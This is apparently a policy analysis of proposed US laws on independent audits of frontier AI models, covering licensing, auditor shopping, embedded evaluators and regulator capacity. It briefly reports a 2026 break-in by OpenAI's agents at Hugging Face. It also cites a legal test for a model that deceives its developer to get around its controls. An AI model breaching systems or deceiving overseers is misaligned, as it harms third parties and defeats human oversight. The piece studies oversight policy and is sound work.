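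Rep. Jay Obernolte's office released the House version for comment in June (*Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The office's *Section-by-Section Summary* says CAISI could revoke an auditor's licence for losing its independence or using obsolete methods. CAISI's director could also order extra audits at any time, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). But as Transformer pointed out, a developer would not have to follow its auditor's recommendations. For three years, the draft would also override state laws aimed specifically at AI development, probably including the Illinois law.

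The accord that President Trump presented in late September has the least force. It encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to CNBC's *AI’s quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), but a company that decided not to would not be breaking the law.

### An audit of promises

Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares AI auditors to accounting firms, which verify that a company has followed the rules. The comparison fits Illinois's law well and also shows what the law leaves out.

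Suppose a developer promises stronger safeguards for any model that solves half of a set of hacking tasks, but gives its model only one try at each task and releases it after a low score. An auditor under the Illinois law could truthfully report that the developer had followed its framework, because the law does not require the auditor to find out what the model could do with more tries. Under the House draft, an auditor would also have to assess whether the framework was adequate, so the auditor would need to know that one try was too few.

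The audits would also be too infrequent. OpenAI launched five models between 1 September and 18 November. At that rate, an annual audit would cover about 23 models, most of which OpenAI would already have replaced. Even the twice-yearly audits in the House draft would each cover about a dozen launches.

Senator Maria Cantwell's October proposal is stricter. She wants government and independent experts to test models continuously, and auditors to verify a developer's safeguards before it releases a model, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Anthropic's draft bill would instead let the government ask a judge to block a release after an evaluator's warning. Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and could chair it again from January, now that her party has won the Senate.

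### The inquiry into the Hugging Face breach

The break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face in July 2026 tested what private evaluators can do after an incident. The outside findings came from METR and Redwood Research rather than a government body.

Neither organisation had any legal power over OpenAI. They sent only a few people, who spent six days there. Even ten people working all six days would have put in 60 working days, about a quarter of one employee's year.

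OpenAI controlled the evidence, including infrastructure data that the investigators could not examine directly. If it had refused to let them stay past the planned two days, they would have had to leave.

The inquiry still supports using private evaluators, because they were on site within weeks and their findings were public. CAISI probably could not have published its own account, since officials had stopped its reports on models in June.

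The Illinois law might not have helped much. Under the bill's earlier text, an incident in which nobody is hurt counts as critical only if it causes catastrophic harm, such as more than $1 billion of damage, or if a model deceives its developer to get around its controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI might have had to report the breach on the second ground, but its lawyers could have argued otherwise. Even a report would not have triggered an outside investigation. The House draft would have done more, because CAISI's director could have sent in a licensed auditor.

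### Evaluators inside the companies

In September Dario Amodei pledged to embed independent evaluators at Anthropic, and Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea for OpenAI. CNBC reported in October that the companies had not settled how to fund the evaluators, how much access to give them or who they would report to.

By then, OpenAI had fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one said former colleagues were now afraid to talk to evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. It said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would announce details in the coming weeks, but it does not seem to have published them since.

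Outsiders can't judge who is right about the dismissals. But an embedded evaluator learns a lot from ordinary conversations with engineers, and the engineers will say less if they think they could be fired for talking.

Anthropic has gone further in practice by giving METR deep access for METR's November study, though Anthropic redacted some of the findings. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators had asked for something stronger in September, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). They wanted each developer to admit several evaluation groups and give them full editorial control and the same access as its own safety staff.

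California may turn some of this into law. Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether the state should require embedded evaluators and what should count as an adequate audit.

### What private auditors would do better

The sponsors of the House draft expect private auditors to be quicker and more inventive than officials. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) called them "inherently more agile than a federal regulator" and able to use the same technologies as the developers. A private firm can hire a researcher quickly and pay them $300,000 without raising the pay of a whole civil service. It can also keep working if the government reorganises a department or removes a director. Several firms working separately might develop different tests, and so notice different problems.

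Auditors' speed has made less difference so far than the sponsors suggest, because it helps little if the developer sends the model late. METR has usually had somewhat longer with unreleased models than AISI and CAISI, but the developer's launch date has limited the testing time of all three.

Private auditors' pay advantage is also smaller than it looks. CNBC notes that most of today's evaluators are non-profits, which, like AISI, can't offer shares. The House draft would let CAISI pay critical technical experts above the ordinary federal scale. If Congress passed that part of the bill, the government would need private auditors less.

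### Shopping for a lenient auditor

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California assemblymember behind the register, says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." An evaluator that publishes an embarrassing finding may lose its next contract. AISI also depends on developers for access, but it doesn't need their money to pay its staff.

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares the use of licensed auditors to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. Suppose a model has a serious flaw that each of three auditors would find 70 per cent of the time, independently of one another. A developer that hired one auditor would have a 30 per cent chance of the flaw being missed, but a developer that could try all three and report only the most favourable result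 would have a chance of about 66 per cent.

- If the agency picks one auditor at random, the flaw goes unreported 30 per cent of the time.
- If the developer can sound out all three and hire one that found nothing, it gets a clean report unless all three find the flaw. That happens 1 − 0.7³ of the time, or about 66 per cent.
- If all three must publish, the flaw escapes only when they all miss it, which happens 0.3³ of the time, or about 3 per cent.

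Real auditors use similar methods and tend to miss the same things, so the differences would be smaller. But the same three auditors could protect the public very well or very poorly depending on who chooses among them.

The new laws address the most obvious ways a developer could influence its auditor. California's approved auditors may not accept pay that depends on the result. The earlier Illinois text has a similar rule and also bars auditors and developers from holding a financial interest in each other. These rules don't stop a developer from switching to a more lenient auditor the next year.

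California also weakened its rule on auditors taking jobs at the companies they audit. An early version of AB 1405 barred them from joining a company within 12 months of auditing it. The law Newsom signed only forbids them to seek or accept a job there during the audit, so an auditor could start work at the developer the week after signing the report.

Siegel-Singh wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a pooled fund, and Anthropic has endorsed this. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators, because developers now either run their own tests or choose the outside testers. A common fund would make an auditor's next payment depend less on its findings, especially if the body running the fund also assigned the auditors. Developers would still control access to their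 models unless the law removed that control.

The House draft would also protect auditors from lawsuits over harm caused by a model they had audited. A small non-profit could hardly do audits without this protection, since being sued over one catastrophe would bankrupt it. But an auditor that can't be sued has less reason to be careful, so the scheme would have to rely more on the threat of revoking its licence.

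### Whether to make audits compulsory

Bauer-Kahan worries that developers will commission audits mainly to reassure the public, and thinks strong legal requirements would prevent this. But Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only because the law demands it. Assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes, he said.

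Both could be right, depending on what the law requires. If a company must obtain a report on whether it followed its own framework, it has a reason to write an undemanding framework. If it must satisfy an auditor that dangerous abilities are under control, that is harder to do with paperwork, but the requirement works only if the auditor is skilled and the agency can judge that skill.

CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) reported that a senior OpenAI executive had endorsed compulsory audits. A company may prefer an auditor it can choose to a government agency, but OpenAI had also just had a serious incident and may have wanted more outside checking.

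### The same few experts

Private auditing does not create more specialists. Fully testing every launch this autumn would have taken the same 250 or so people, whoever employed them. Dividing the work among competing firms might even raise the number needed, since each firm would have to build and maintain its own tests.

METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, another non-profit, are all small and compete with AISI, CAISI and the developers for the same staff. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who wants the NSA to review models, said in November that outside testers lacked the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, MeriTalk reported. He was promoting his own bill, but his argument is reasonable for biological and chemical weapons, where a good test may draw on secrets that few private researchers are allowed to see.

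In their guidelines, O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues say they think a proper assessment needs experts in subjects from cybersecurity to mental health and physical safety, and should also examine the incentives inside the company. An audit firm could hire some of these experts for a few weeks at a time. Engineers who can draw out a model's full ability are harder to hire for short periods, because developers want them all year.

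### What the agency would still have to know

Supervising auditors also costs money. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reported the state's estimate that the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The estimate was for an earlier version of the bill, but its upper figure equals CAISI's whole appropriation for 2026, and the officials it would fund would not do any testing themselves.

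California also dropped the body that might have had the most expertise, a state AI Standards and Safety Commission. An earlier version of the bill relied on it, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813*. The signed law leaves the work to the Government Operations Agency, with help from working groups that must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Those engineers know the subject, but their employers would be the auditors' customers. In Illinois, developers redact the reports before they go to the emergency management agency and the attorney general.

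A regulator that supervises thousands of audits can check a random sample and learn a lot about each audit firm. If there are perhaps five large developers, Illinois would receive about five audits a year and the House draft would produce about ten, not counting any that CAISI requested. An agency could not learn much by sampling so few audits, so it would have to check nearly all of them closely and sometimes repeat the tests.

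An agency could also test auditors before licensing them, by training a small model with a hidden dangerous ability and seeing which applicants could find it. This would be a much better test than a form listing their qualifications, but the agency would need engineers who could build such a model and update the test as methods improved.

CAISI is better placed than the state agencies to license auditors because it has completed more than 40 evaluations. The House draft would have it keep evaluating AI systems while it licensed auditors, so its staff could stay in practice. They would need that practice to use CAISI's power to revoke licences for obsolete methods, because tests can become outdated quickly, as AISI's hacking tests did when they went from useful to too easy within months. An official who had never run such a test might renew the licence of an auditor still using last year's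 version.
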